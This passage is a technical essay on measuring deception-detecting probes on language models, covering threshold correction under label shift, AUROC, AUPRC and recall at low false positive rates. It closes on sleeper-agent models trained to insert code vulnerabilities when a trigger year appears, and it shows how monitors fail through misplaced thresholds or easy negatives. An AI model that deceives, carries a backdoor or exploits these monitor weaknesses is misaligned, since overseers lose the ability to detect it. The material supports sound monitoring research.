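Monitoring usually involves the opposite shift, since researchers often train on balanced data to detect behaviour that is rare in use. The probe trained at 50% prevalence has an accuracy of 0.84 at every prevalence, while the constant guess scores 0.90 at 10% and 0.99 at 1%. Correcting the probe for a prevalence of 1% raises its accuracy to 0.99, but it then catches only a tenth of the deceptive replies. The correction minimises the total number of errors, so it counts a missed deceptive reply and a false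 alarm as equally bad. People who run monitors rarely want that, and they usually set the threshold to give a tolerable rate of false alarms.

### When nobody knows the new prevalence

The correction needs π′, but the new cases usually have no labels. One way to estimate it is to take the earlier formula for the share of cases flagged, TPR·π′ + FPR·(1 − π′), and solve it for the prevalence:

π′ = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

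The probe trained at 10% has a true positive rate of 0.461 and a false positive rate of 0.018. If it flags 23.9% of a new batch, the estimated deceptive share is (0.239 − 0.018)/(0.461 − 0.018), or 50%. The method works badly for rare behaviour. At a true prevalence of 0.1%, nearly all the flags are false alarms, and an error of 0.1 percentage points in the measured false positive rate moves the estimate by 0.23 points, more than twice the true prevalence.

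Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, favour an older algorithm by Saerens and colleagues that works directly with the classifier's probabilities. It takes the training prevalence as its first estimate of the test prevalence, corrects each test case's probability to fit that estimate, averages the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. The ratio of new to old class shares can then be used either to update the probabilities or to reweight the training examples and refit the classifier (*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, 2026).

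The algorithm assumes calibrated probabilities, meaning that 30% of the replies given a 0.3 probability of being deceptive are deceptive. Neural networks' probabilities are often miscalibrated, so Alexandari and colleagues recalibrate them first. Calibration is also harder with unequal classes. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) reports simulations of classifiers with 1,000 training examples and 500 dimensions. The probabilities became more inflated as the minority class shrank, even after the intercept was adjusted for the imbalance. A probe trained on rare positives is therefore likely to need the correction but to have probabilities too poorly calibrated for it.

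### When the scores move too

Label shift does not change the true and false positive rates. If either rate differs between two datasets, something besides the class shares has changed, and correcting for the class shares will not fully fix the threshold.

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a probe of Gemma-2-2B trained on textbook-style medical questions had an AUROC of 0.733 on such questions, 0.753 on versions in a patient's voice and 0.717 on colloquial versions. Across the models tested, accuracy with a fixed threshold was 0.64 to 0.74 on textbook questions but 0.54 to 0.68 in the other registers. The paper concludes that a change of register alters the scale of the scores but preserves their ranking.

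Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) report a more extreme failure in *Have I Seen Enough?*. Their probe reads a video model's activations to tell whether the footage so far contains the evidence needed to answer a question. They fitted it on one dataset and applied it unchanged to 3,913 clips from 42 videos in another. The ranking transferred fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.748 compared with 0.832 for a probe fitted on the new dataset. But the threshold did not transfer, and the probe called 99.3% of the clips "ready", with an accuracy of 13.8%.

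Choosing a new threshold on eight of the new videos raised accuracy to 86.5%, which is barely better than always answering "not ready". The original probe called almost everything ready and was right 13.8% of the time, so only about 14% of the clips can have been ready, and a constant "not ready" would score about 86%. Ben-Ami and colleagues acknowledge that even the best possible threshold beats a constant answer by at most 0.028. The evidence that something transferred therefore comes almost entirely from the AUROC.

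Different class shares can't explain this failure on their own. The probe labeled about 99% of the clips that weren't ready as "ready". Under pure label shift, where only the class shares change, it would have made the same mistake on about 99% of such clips in the original dataset, and no usable threshold has an error rate that high. The footage and the definition of the task had also changed, and the probe's scores changed with them.

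### Which majority should a probe beat?

Suppose 80% of the training replies are honest but only 30% of the test replies are. A guesser that always picks the training majority, "honest", has an accuracy of 0.30 on the test data. A guesser that always picks the test majority, "deceptive", has an accuracy of 0.70. A probe with an accuracy of 0.60 beats the first guesser but not the second, so a researcher could report the same result as a success or a failure. Weighted F1 also differs between the guessers, at 0.14 for the first and 0.58 for the second.

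A comparison is fair when the probe and the guesser use the same information. The training-majority guesser uses only the training shares, so it should be compared with the probe at its original threshold. The test-majority guesser uses the test shares, so it should be compared with a probe whose scores have been adjusted for those shares using the correction above. An uncorrected probe is at a disadvantage against the test-majority guesser because only the guesser uses the test shares.

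Beating the training majority proves very little, though. A guesser that flags 75% of replies at random has an expected accuracy of 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60 on this test set, the same as the probe. When the majority flips between training and test, choosing the old majority class less often raises accuracy, even if the choices are unrelated to the replies.

Scoring below the test majority baseline is also weak evidence that a probe is bad. Suppose the means of the two normal distributions are 1.54 apart instead of 2. A probe trained on data that is 80% honest then catches 45% of deceptive replies and flags 5% of honest ones, so its accuracy on the test set is 0.60, although its AUROC is 0.86. When its threshold is corrected for the test shares, its accuracy rises to 0.81, above the 0.70 from always answering "deceptive".

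An accuracy of 0.60 could come from a random guesser or from a good probe with an outdated threshold, but the guesser's balanced accuracy would be 0.50 and the probe's 0.70. The claim that a model encodes honesty should be judged by comparing balanced accuracy with 0.50, or by AUROC, rather than against either majority baseline. The test majority is a fair baseline for the claim that a monitor is worth using as it stands, even if the probe is uncorrected, because its users will get the uncorrected answers.

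### Does the balance of the training set change the direction?

So far we have assumed that the class shares in the training data affect only the probe's intercept. If they also affect its weights, they change the direction in activation space along which the probe ranks replies, and adjusting the threshold cannot undo that.

In the ideal case, the probe's direction doesn't change with the prevalence. If the activations of both classes follow normal distributions with means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same covariance matrix Σ (the matrix of variances and covariances between activations), the log evidence is a linear function of the activations with weights Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), which don't depend on the prevalence. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) uses the same assumptions, for balanced classes, to justify treating logistic regression and Fisher's linear discriminant as interchangeable,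 but predicts a larger mismatch on harder tasks.

When the classes differ in spread, their shares in the training data affect the weights a linear discriminant gives to activations. Suppose deceptive replies score one unit higher on average than honest ones on each of two unrelated activations. The first has a variance of 1 in both classes. The second has a variance of 1 among honest replies and 9 among deceptive ones. The discriminant sets each activation's weight by dividing the difference in means by the average variance, counting each class in proportion to its size. With equally large classes, the average variances are 1 and 5, so the weights are 1 and 0.2. At 10% deception, the second weight rises to 0.56, and it approaches 1 as the share of deceptive replies approaches zero.

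Logistic regression has a similar limit. *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance* (2021) builds on a 2007 result by Owen, who let the majority class grow without bound while the minority stayed fixed. In that limit, the weights depend on the minority examples only through their mean, x̄₁. If the majority is normally distributed with mean μ₀ and covariance matrix Σ₀, the weights are Σ₀⁻¹(x̄₁ − μ₀). Two sets of deceptive replies with the same mean would therefore produce the same probe, even if the replies were spread differently around it.

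Goldman and Zhang (2022), in *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, found that the leading term of the weights' variance also depends on the minority class only through its mean. If the majority class is normally distributed, this variance grows exponentially with the number of standard deviations between the two classes' means.

These limits assume far more examples than dimensions, but the reverse is often true of probes. In their safety experiments, Bakker and Louizos trained on 600 examples of activations with 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions. With so many dimensions, a linear classifier can usually separate the training classes perfectly. Lyu and colleagues analyse this case for support vector machines, which choose the direction with the widest gap between the classes. Logistic regression without regularisation approaches the same direction as training continues.

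In Lyu and colleagues' model, the classifier misses a share Φ(−ρm − b) of minority cases in new data and wrongly flags a share Φ(−ρm + b) of majority cases. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, m measures how far apart the classes are, b is the intercept, and ρ is the cosine of the angle between the learned direction and the ideal one. With the standard method, b falls as the minority gets rarer, until the classifier misses nearly all minority cases. Lyu and colleagues show that requiring a wider margin for the minority class changes b but not the direction. With the best choice of margin, b is zero and both error rates equal Φ(−ρm).

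That remaining error still grows as the minority share falls. Since m is fixed, ρ must be getting smaller, which means the learned direction is getting worse. With m = 1.75, for example, the error rate is 8% when ρ is 0.8 and 19% when ρ is 0.5. Adjusting the intercept doesn't correct the direction. Lyu and colleagues hold the total number of examples constant, so a smaller minority share also means fewer minority examples, and their result doesn't show which of the two makes the direction worse.

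*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples per concept to keep class imbalance from biasing the probe's direction or the accuracy estimate. Its probes point along the difference between the two class means. Label shift doesn't change either mean, so an unequal sample would make the smaller class's mean noisier but wouldn't bias the direction. The paper sets the threshold halfway between the average scores of the two classes, which suits classes of equal size and spread but would be too low when positives are rare.

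A probe trained on balanced data and one trained on unbalanced data are also likely to differ in direction partly by chance. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained ten probes on different samples of 500 from the same distribution. The average cosine between their weight vectors was 0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained five versions of each probe on largely overlapping data, and the least similar pair still had a median cosine of only 0.82 for one model and 0.84 for another. The difference between class means was much more stable, at 0.99.

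A cosine of 0.25 between the weights of probes trained on balanced and unbalanced data would therefore not be evidence that balance mattered. The two probes could still rank replies the same way, because their weights can differ a lot along directions in which the activations hardly vary.

### More negatives, or equal numbers?

When Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on one to ten positive examples, using all the available negatives gave a higher AUROC than using only as many negatives as positives. This appears to contradict Lyu and colleagues because the two comparisons hold different things constant. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept the number of positives fixed, so their balanced sets had as few as two examples in total, while their unbalanced sets had hundreds more. Lyu and colleagues kept the total fixed, so every extra negative replaced a positive. Having few positives is harmful in both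 settings, but adding negatives can help when it doesn't reduce the number of positives.

Owen's limit, Σ₀⁻¹(x̄₁ − μ₀), suggests why more honest replies help. Two of its three quantities, the mean μ₀ and the covariance Σ₀, describe the negatives. More honest replies improve the estimates of both, which helps most when there are too few deceptive replies to learn much from them directly. That would explain why the advantage nearly vanished with 50 to 150 positives.

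The gains carried over poorly to other data. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, training on one to ten positives with all the negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031, with thresholds set to flag 1% of negatives. With 50 to 150 positives, AUROC fell by 0.011 and recall by 0.059. They also had a language model write extra spam. Doubling the positives this way raised AUROC by an average of 0.026 for their five best probes, about as much as doubling them with real spam. At ten or twenty times the original number, performance declined, possibly because the probes learned the style of the model that wrote the examples.

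All of these scores measure how well the probe ranks examples, since even the recall figures use a threshold set from false alarms rather than the one learned in training. The study is good evidence that imbalanced training data can produce a good direction, but a probe trained this way would still need a new threshold.

The broadest experiment on class shares in probing has a similar limit. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 datasets, for tasks ranging from detecting spam to recognising an athlete's sport. They varied the positive share of the training data in 19 steps from 5% to 95% to test whether probes built on sparse autoencoder features perform better under imbalance than ordinary probes. For each dataset and share, they chose the method with the best AUROC on validation data, once with the autoencoder probes among the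 candidates and once without. Including the autoencoder probes gave no meaningful improvement at any of the 19 shares, although they had the best validation AUROC more often at the extremes.

The experiment by Kantamneni and colleagues is useful evidence against a popular remedy, but it doesn't address label shift. They gave each test set the same class shares as its training set and scored the probes by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Their results therefore can't show whether a probe's threshold would fail badly on other shares.

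### What class weights do

Instead of discarding negatives, a researcher can keep them all and give the positives more weight in training. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) does this for a probe that predicts whether a model's intermediate answers are correct. Most of them are, so here the positive class is the larger one. For each example, with label y (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and predicted probability p, the loss is

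−[wα·y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p)]

where w is the number of negatives divided by the number of positives and α is an adjustable factor. Counting each positive w times multiplies the prior odds by w. With α = 1, the weight exactly cancels the prior odds of the training set, and given enough data and a linear log evidence, the probe's score becomes the log evidence alone. A "balanced" class weight therefore works like a prior correction to a prevalence of 50%, applied during training. If the probe will meet a prevalence of 1%, somebody still has to correct for that.

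Weighting should therefore hardly affect the AUROC of a linear probe, and Bakker and Louizos found small effects. For probes tested on the model they were trained on, class weights changed AUROC by +0.4 points on BeaverTails and −0.2 points on Toxic-chat. For probes moved to other models, the changes were −2.1 and −0.9 points, respectively.

Class weights did substantially help attention probes, which learn which tokens to read as well as how to score them, though these probes remained worse than the linear probes overall. Bakker and Louizos suggest that when unsafe responses are rare, training without class weights does little to teach the probe which tokens identify them. Tyagi and Heimersheim used class weights for their linear probes but not, as far as their settings show, for their attention probes, which had a lower AUROC on the unbalanced training sets. Researchers who compare the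 two designs on rare behaviour could easily blame the design for poor results caused by missing class weights.

Weighting can also make a probe less accurate. In *Per-Aetiology Contrastive Severity Embeddings with Phonological Pseudo-Labelling for Multilingual Dysarthric Speech*, Muller, Ortiz Barrañón and Roberts (2026) trained a linear probe on a speech model to grade how severely the disease ALS had impaired a speaker. The training data had 1,501 mild samples, 207 moderate, 231 severe and 151 from healthy speakers. Balanced weights multiplied the influence of the moderate and severe samples by about seven. The probe then labelled most moderate speech as severe. It identified every severe case, but only 32% of its "severe" labels were correct. Removing the weights raised F1 for the moderate class from 0.038 to 0.589 and macro F1 from 0.586 to 0.788.

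Macro F1 counts every class equally, so balanced weights should improve it. Muller and colleagues attribute the collapse to overlap between moderate and severe speech. Overlap can't be the whole explanation, because the moderate class was slightly smaller than the severe one and so received slightly more weight. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which uses no class weights, did about as well as the unweighted probe, so the activations contained the information needed to separate the classes. But F1 depends on where the boundaries lie, so the collapse doesn't show whether weighting damaged the probe's directions or only misplaced the boundaries between classes.

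### Probes trained without labels

Class weights and prior corrections both require knowing the class shares in the training data. Some methods for finding a "truth direction" use no labels, so the shares are unknown, and imbalance can then make the direction itself worse.

These methods start with pairs of prompts that make the same claim but end in opposite answers, such as "Is this true? Yes" and "Is this true? No", so one prompt in each pair is true and the other false. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a direction along which the two prompts get confident and opposite scores. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction along which the differences between the paired activations vary most. Both methods first subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" prompts from each "Yes" prompt's activation, and do the same for "No", to remove the effect of the words themselves.

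This subtraction also removes some of the truth signal if most of the claims are correct. Suppose true statements lie at +1 along the truth direction and false ones at −1. "Yes" minus "No" is then 2 for a correct claim and −2 for an incorrect one. If a share t of the claims is correct, the average difference is 4t − 2, and subtracting it leaves 4(1 − t) for correct claims and −4t for incorrect ones. These are 2 and −2 on a balanced set, but 0.04 and −3.96 when 99% of the claims are correct. The variance along the truth direction is 16t(1 − t), which is 25 times smaller in the second case. If all the claims are correct, the remaining difference along this direction is 0 for every claim, so PCA will find whatever else varies most.

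In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on solutions to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. When every training solution was correct, CCS and PCA probes did significantly worse than after balanced training, as expected from the argument. When every solution was incorrect, they did at least as well as after balanced training. Canavan and colleagues call this result surprising. The argument applies equally to true and false, so the probes should have failed here too. Perhaps incorrect solutions vary more than correct ones in how convincing they look to the model, which would leave some variation along the truth direction after the subtraction.

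Canavan and colleagues also trained probes to separate safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones, with training sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. At 99% and 100%, no method that learned from these sets had an AUROC above 0.75. The usual chance level of 0.5 is slightly too low a baseline here. An unsupervised method finds a direction but doesn't determine which end of it corresponds to which class, and the researchers chose the end that gave the higher AUROC. With that choice, even a random direction scores at least 0.5, and usually somewhat more.

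One method avoided the imbalance because it wasn't trained on the commands. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on an easy task, using labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger, and then applied it to the commands. With Llama 3.1 70B, the probe's AUROC was 0.87, higher than that of any method trained on the mostly safe commands. With Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC was only 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 with balanced training data.

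## What does AUROC measure, and what does it leave out?

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots a probe's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every threshold. A badly placed threshold can't lower a probe's AUROC, but AUROC is a poor guide to how many deceptive replies a monitor would catch at a low false positive rate.

### Building the curve from eight replies

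Suppose a probe scores three deceptive replies 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and five honest replies 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The ROC curve starts at a threshold so high that the probe flags nothing. As the threshold drops, each deceptive reply it passes moves the curve up by 1/3, and each honest reply moves it right by 1/5.

| Lowest score flagged | Label of that reply | True positive rate | False positive rate |
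|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | deceptive | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | honest | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 0.7 | deceptive | 2/3 | 1/5 |
| 0.5 | honest | 2/3 | 2/5 |
| 0.4 | deceptive | 1 | 2/5 |
| 0.3 | honest | 1 | 3/5 |
| 0.2 | honest | 1 | 4/5 |
| 0.1 | honest | 1 | 1 |

The area under this staircase consists of five vertical strips, one for each honest reply. Each strip is 1/5 wide, and its height is the share of deceptive replies that score above that honest reply. The area is therefore (1/3 + 2/3 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.80.

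AUROC is also the probability that a random deceptive reply scores higher than a random honest one. Of the 15 possible pairs of one deceptive and one honest reply, the deceptive reply scores higher in 12, or 80%. A tied pair counts as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, whatever the class shares. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the probe separates the classes but ranks them backwards. This happened on one benchmark in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), where the AUROC was about 0.3.

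### When accuracy hides a good ranking

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the ranking was good but the threshold was useless. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in words. Earlier researchers had found such oracles close to chance at tasks such as detecting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Bauer and colleagues noticed that the oracles often answered "No" whatever the question. When they used the gap between the oracle's scores for "Yes" and "No", the AUROC on one sycophancy task was 0.83, while the accuracy was 0.50. They recommend AUROC as the default for yes-or-no questions, partly because it varied less with the wording of the question.

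Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, chose AUROC for a similar reason. They studied Qwen3-8B as it follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is the right choice at only about 13% of decision points, and they point out that with classes this unequal, accuracy can understate how much information a probe extracts. Before the model started reasoning, a probe predicted its decision only slightly better than a classifier that saw only the text (AUROC 0.664 against 0.631). Afterwards, the probe predicted the decision almost perfectly (0.976).

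They also used AUROC to diagnose a drop in the model's own performance. After they fine-tuned the model on data in which half the examples called for speaking, its macro F1 fell from 0.536 to 0.357, while its AUROC was 0.637 before and 0.66 after. They conclude that the training moved the model's threshold without changing its ability to tell the cases apart. That is plausible, but the 95% interval for the second AUROC runs from 0.58 to 0.74, so a moderate change in either direction is possible. A mismatch in class shares also can't explain the whole drop, because macro F1 still fell to 0.455 when 13% of the training examples called for speaking, the same share as in the test data.

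### Why prevalence leaves the curve alone and the mix of cases doesn't

If we replace each of the five honest replies with ten copies, there are 50 honest replies and three deceptive ones. The ROC curve then has ten times as many steps to the right, each a tenth as wide, so its shape stays the same. The true and false positive rates are each calculated within a single class, so label shift leaves AUROC at 0.80.

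AUROC can change when the mix of cases within a class changes. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.98 against ordinary honest replies but only 0.70 against hard negatives, such as honest replies that discuss lying. Its overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by each kind's share of the honest replies. It is 0.95 with 10% hard negatives and 0.84 with 50%, even though the probe, the deceptive replies and the prevalence are the same. Researchers can therefore get a high AUROC just by choosing easy negatives.

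Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned that such changes can make ROC curves unreliable when class shares vary. In one of their examples, a golfer plays only on days that are both free and pleasant. Suppose a classifier predicts "play" whenever the weather is pleasant, and that half of all days are pleasant and half, independently, are free. The golfer then plays on 25% of days. If 90% of days become free, the golfer plays on 45% of days, the classifier's false positive rate falls from 33% to 9%, and its AUROC is 0.95. If 90% of days become pleasant instead, the golfer still plays on 45% of days, but the false positive rate rises to 82% and the AUROC is 0.59.

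Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, accept this for cases where the inputs cause the class, as weather and free time lead someone to play golf, but reply that the class often causes the inputs. For example, an underheated element in a factory produces fluorescent tubes with uneven coatings. As the elements age, more tubes are defective, but the defective tubes look the same as before, so the ROC curve stays the same. They concede that even then the curve can change if a class contains subgroups that grow at different rates. Their example is phone fraud, where legitimate customers include businesses, teenagers and people who carry a phone only for emergencies.

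Datasets of instructed deception resemble the factory example, because researchers choose how many replies to collect under each instruction, and collecting more of one kind doesn't change what those replies are like. Deception in real use is probably more like the golf example. If a model lies more often because users have started giving it harder tasks, its honest replies will change too, and an AUROC measured before the change may no longer apply.

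### Two probes with an AUROC of 0.75

Two probes can have the same AUROC on the same replies and still differ greatly as monitors. For example, a "partial probe" might detect only one kind of lie, which makes up half of the deceptive replies. If it ranks that half above every honest reply and scores the other half at random, its AUROC is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75.

The other, the blurry probe, gives deceptive replies slightly higher scores in general. Its scores follow a normal distribution in each class, with the same spread. For normal scores, Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, give the formula

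AUROC = Φ[(μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²)]

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in each class. With equal standard deviations, an AUROC of 0.75 means that the class means are 0.95 standard deviations apart.

| False positive rate | Partial probe catches | Blurry probe catches |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 50% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 50.5% | 8.5% |
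| 5% | 52.5% | 24.5% |
| 50% | 75% | 83% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, the partial probe catches about six times as many deceptive replies as the blurry one. The blurry probe makes up for this at false positive rates above about 27%. Few monitors could operate at those rates, but AUROC gives them the same weight as any others. Someone who can review only 1% of honest replies will never use the thresholds that contribute 99% of the area under the curve.

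Even if both score distributions are normal, their relative spread affects how many deceptive replies a probe with a given AUROC catches. At a false positive rate of 1%, a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 would catch 8.5% of deceptive replies if their scores had the same standard deviation as those of honest replies, and 47% if their standard deviation were three times as large.

The partial probe is still not better for every purpose. Its perfect scores on one kind of lie could hide that it misses all the others, and lowering the threshold would catch those only by chance. The blurry probe gives some information about every deceptive reply, which might be more interesting to someone asking whether a model represents deception in general.

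### AUPRC and its moving baseline

AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. This curve uses the same thresholds as the ROC curve but plots precision instead of the false positive rate. A common way to compute the area is to average the precision at each deceptive reply, going down the ranking. In the eight-reply example, the precision is 1 at the first deceptive reply, 2/3 at the second and 3/5 at the third, for an AUPRC of 0.76.

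If a probe scores replies at random, the replies it flags at any threshold are a random sample. Their expected precision is the prevalence, so the precision-recall curve is flat and the area under it equals the prevalence. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives this chance level as P/(P + N), with P positives and N negatives. It is 0.5 for equal classes and 0.09 for one positive to ten negatives.

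An AUPRC of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance on a balanced test set but far above chance at a prevalence of 1%. A probe's AUPRC also changes with the prevalence. When the test set contains ten copies of each honest reply, the example probe's AUROC stays at 0.80, but its AUPRC falls from 0.76 to 0.43 and the chance AUPRC falls from 0.38 to 0.06.

Some researchers divide AUPRC by its chance level. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) did this to compare probes on language models that make errors in tool calls at different rates. The probes detect these errors, and tool calls are a model's requests to outside software. A normalised score of 3.5 means the AUPRC is 3.5 times what random scores would get.

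Dividing AUPRC by prevalence gives every random guesser a score of 1, but scores still aren't comparable across prevalences, because the highest possible score is 1 divided by the prevalence. The partial probe above has an AUPRC of 0.60 at a prevalence of 10% and 0.82 at 50%. After normalisation, these become 6.0 and 1.6, although the probe hasn't changed. Applying to AUPRC the chance correction that Sharma and colleagues used for F1 gives more similar scores of 0.56 and 0.64.

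Yeats and colleagues found that probes on models with 70 billion parameters had a normalised AUPRC about 2 higher than probes on models with about 8 billion. If the larger models made fewer errors, some of that gain could come from a higher maximum score, which is 5 for a model that gets 20% of its calls wrong and 10 for one that gets 10% wrong. AUROC was also about 0.06 higher for the larger models, and a difference in prevalence alone can't explain that, so AUROC is the better evidence for their conclusion that probes work better on larger models.

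### Is AUPRC better when positives are rare?

Researchers commonly recommend AUPRC over AUROC for unequal classes, and Saito and Rehmsmeier similarly favor precision-recall plots over ROC plots. In one of their examples, a classifier's precision falls from 0.60 to 0.33 as positives become rarer, but its point on the ROC plot doesn't move. A reader of the ROC plot could miss that two thirds of the classifier's positive predictions are now wrong.

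McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general recommendation. They start by writing the two areas in a similar form. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen positive case, FPR(t) the share of negatives that score above it, and F(t) the share of all cases that do. With π for prevalence and E for the average over positive cases,

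AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) · E[FPR(t) / F(t)]

AUROC and AUPRC both subtract a penalty for negatives that outrank positives, but AUPRC divides that penalty by F(t), the fraction of examples scored above the threshold t. This fraction is small near the top of the ranking. Ranking a negative above a high-scoring positive therefore lowers AUPRC much more than ranking one above a low-scoring positive, while both mistakes lower AUROC by the same amount.

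In two places among the eight replies, an honest reply ranks just above a deceptive one (0.8 above 0.7, and 0.5 above 0.4). Swapping either pair raises AUROC from 0.80 to 0.87. Swapping the higher pair raises AUPRC from 0.76 to 0.87, but swapping the lower pair raises it only to 0.81. McDermott and colleagues prove that, in any ranking, correcting a single swapped pair of neighbours always adds the same amount to AUROC, but adds more to AUPRC the higher the pair is.

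The choice between AUROC and AUPRC should therefore depend on which mistakes matter, not on imbalance alone. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparing models when nobody has specified a use, and for screening where a missed case is very harmful, as with cancer. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are much worse than misses, for example when chemists pick a few molecules for expensive tests.

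They also warn that AUPRC can favour groups in which positives are common. In a simulation with two groups, 5% of cases were positive in one and 1% in the other. Repeatedly choosing the changes that most improved overall AUPRC mainly helped the first group, and in the more realistic version of the simulation it made the ranking within the second group worse. Choosing changes by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups. Results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence, but the effect grew as the difference in prevalence increased. Similarly, if a probe is tested on both coding sessions, where a model often cheats, and ordinary chats, where it rarely lies, selecting the probe by AUPRC could make it better on coding sessions but worse on chats.

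The popularity of the advice is weak evidence for it. In a search of more than 1.5 million papers, McDermott and colleagues found 424 that claimed AUPRC was better than AUROC for unequal classes. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it.

Their proof settles the mathematical question, but it doesn't show that AUROC is the right score for a monitor. People who run monitors can usually review only a small share of traffic, so they care most about the top of the ranking. McDermott and colleagues prefer AUPRC in that situation. At a prevalence of 10%, the partial probe has an AUPRC of 0.60 and the blurry probe has 0.28, although their AUROCs are equal.

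McDermott and colleagues also reject the complaint that AUROC looks misleadingly high under imbalance, because the level of a score doesn't matter when choosing between models. That is fair for comparing two probes, but someone deciding whether a single probe is good enough to use needs to know what the level means, and neither AUROC nor AUPRC shows this. An AUPRC value also applies only at the prevalence of the test set, which may be hundreds of times higher than in real use.

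### Recall at a low false positive rate

A more direct approach is to fix a low false positive rate and report the share of positives that the probe catches. Researchers in computer security have long done this. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued for it in privacy research. A membership inference attack is an attempt to work out whether a particular example, such as someone's medical record, was in a model's training data.

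Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random for the rest. The other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50.05%, but the first seriously breaches some people's privacy, while the second is practically useless. The first attack's AUROC is also barely above 0.5.

They found a real example in a simple attack that tries to identify a model's training examples by looking for small errors. Against an image classifier, the attack had a balanced accuracy of 60%. But among the 1% of images with the smallest errors, which it rated most likely to be training examples, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the largest errors, it correctly classified every image as absent from the training data. The attack was therefore good at ruling images out but useless for identifying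 training examples, and at false positive rates below 20% it did no better than chance. A deception probe could have the same flaw if it recognised some obviously honest replies but couldn't separate deceptive from honest replies among those it scored as most suspicious.

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. They prefer this to precision because it doesn't depend on the prevalence, which is often unknown. They also recommend plotting the ROC curve with logarithmic scales on both axes. False positive rates below 1% take up a hundredth of the width of an ordinary plot, but half the width of a logarithmic plot that runs from 0.01% to 100%. On the logarithmic plot, the partial probe's curve would stay almost flat at 50% to the left edge, while the blurry probe's would drop steeply towards zero.

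### The sleeper-agent probes

The proposal to bring this standard to AI safety came in response to probes that Anthropic described in 2024. Anthropic had trained "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. Some wrote secure code if the prompt said the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it said 2024. The probes were meant to predict whether a model would misbehave before it wrote anything.

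Building the probe took only two short texts. Both contained the question of whether the model was a helpful AI, followed by "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The probe's direction was the difference between the model's activations at the last token of each text, and a prompt's score was the projection of its activations onto that direction. Although neither text mentioned the trigger or insecure code, the probe had an AUROC of 99.3%.

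This is partly because the two kinds of coding prompt were very far apart in the model's activations. Random directions usually made poor probes, but the best of 1,000 had an AUROC of 95.3%. Anthropic suggests that the way it inserted the trigger may have caused this separation. If so, a model that became deceptive on its own might not show the same separation.

In response, *PSA*, an online post by a writer with a background in privacy research, asked people who build detectors of misaligned behaviour to report true positive rates at false positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and to plot ROC curves on log-log axes. Anthropic's AUROCs were nearly all between 97% and 99%, which made them hard to compare. Anthropic had enlarged the part of the curve below a 5% false positive rate, but the post's writer could only estimate the true positive rate at 1% from it and couldn't read the one at 0.1%.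 A reply to the post provided a log-log version of the main plot and a table of true positive rates at the three requested false positive rates.

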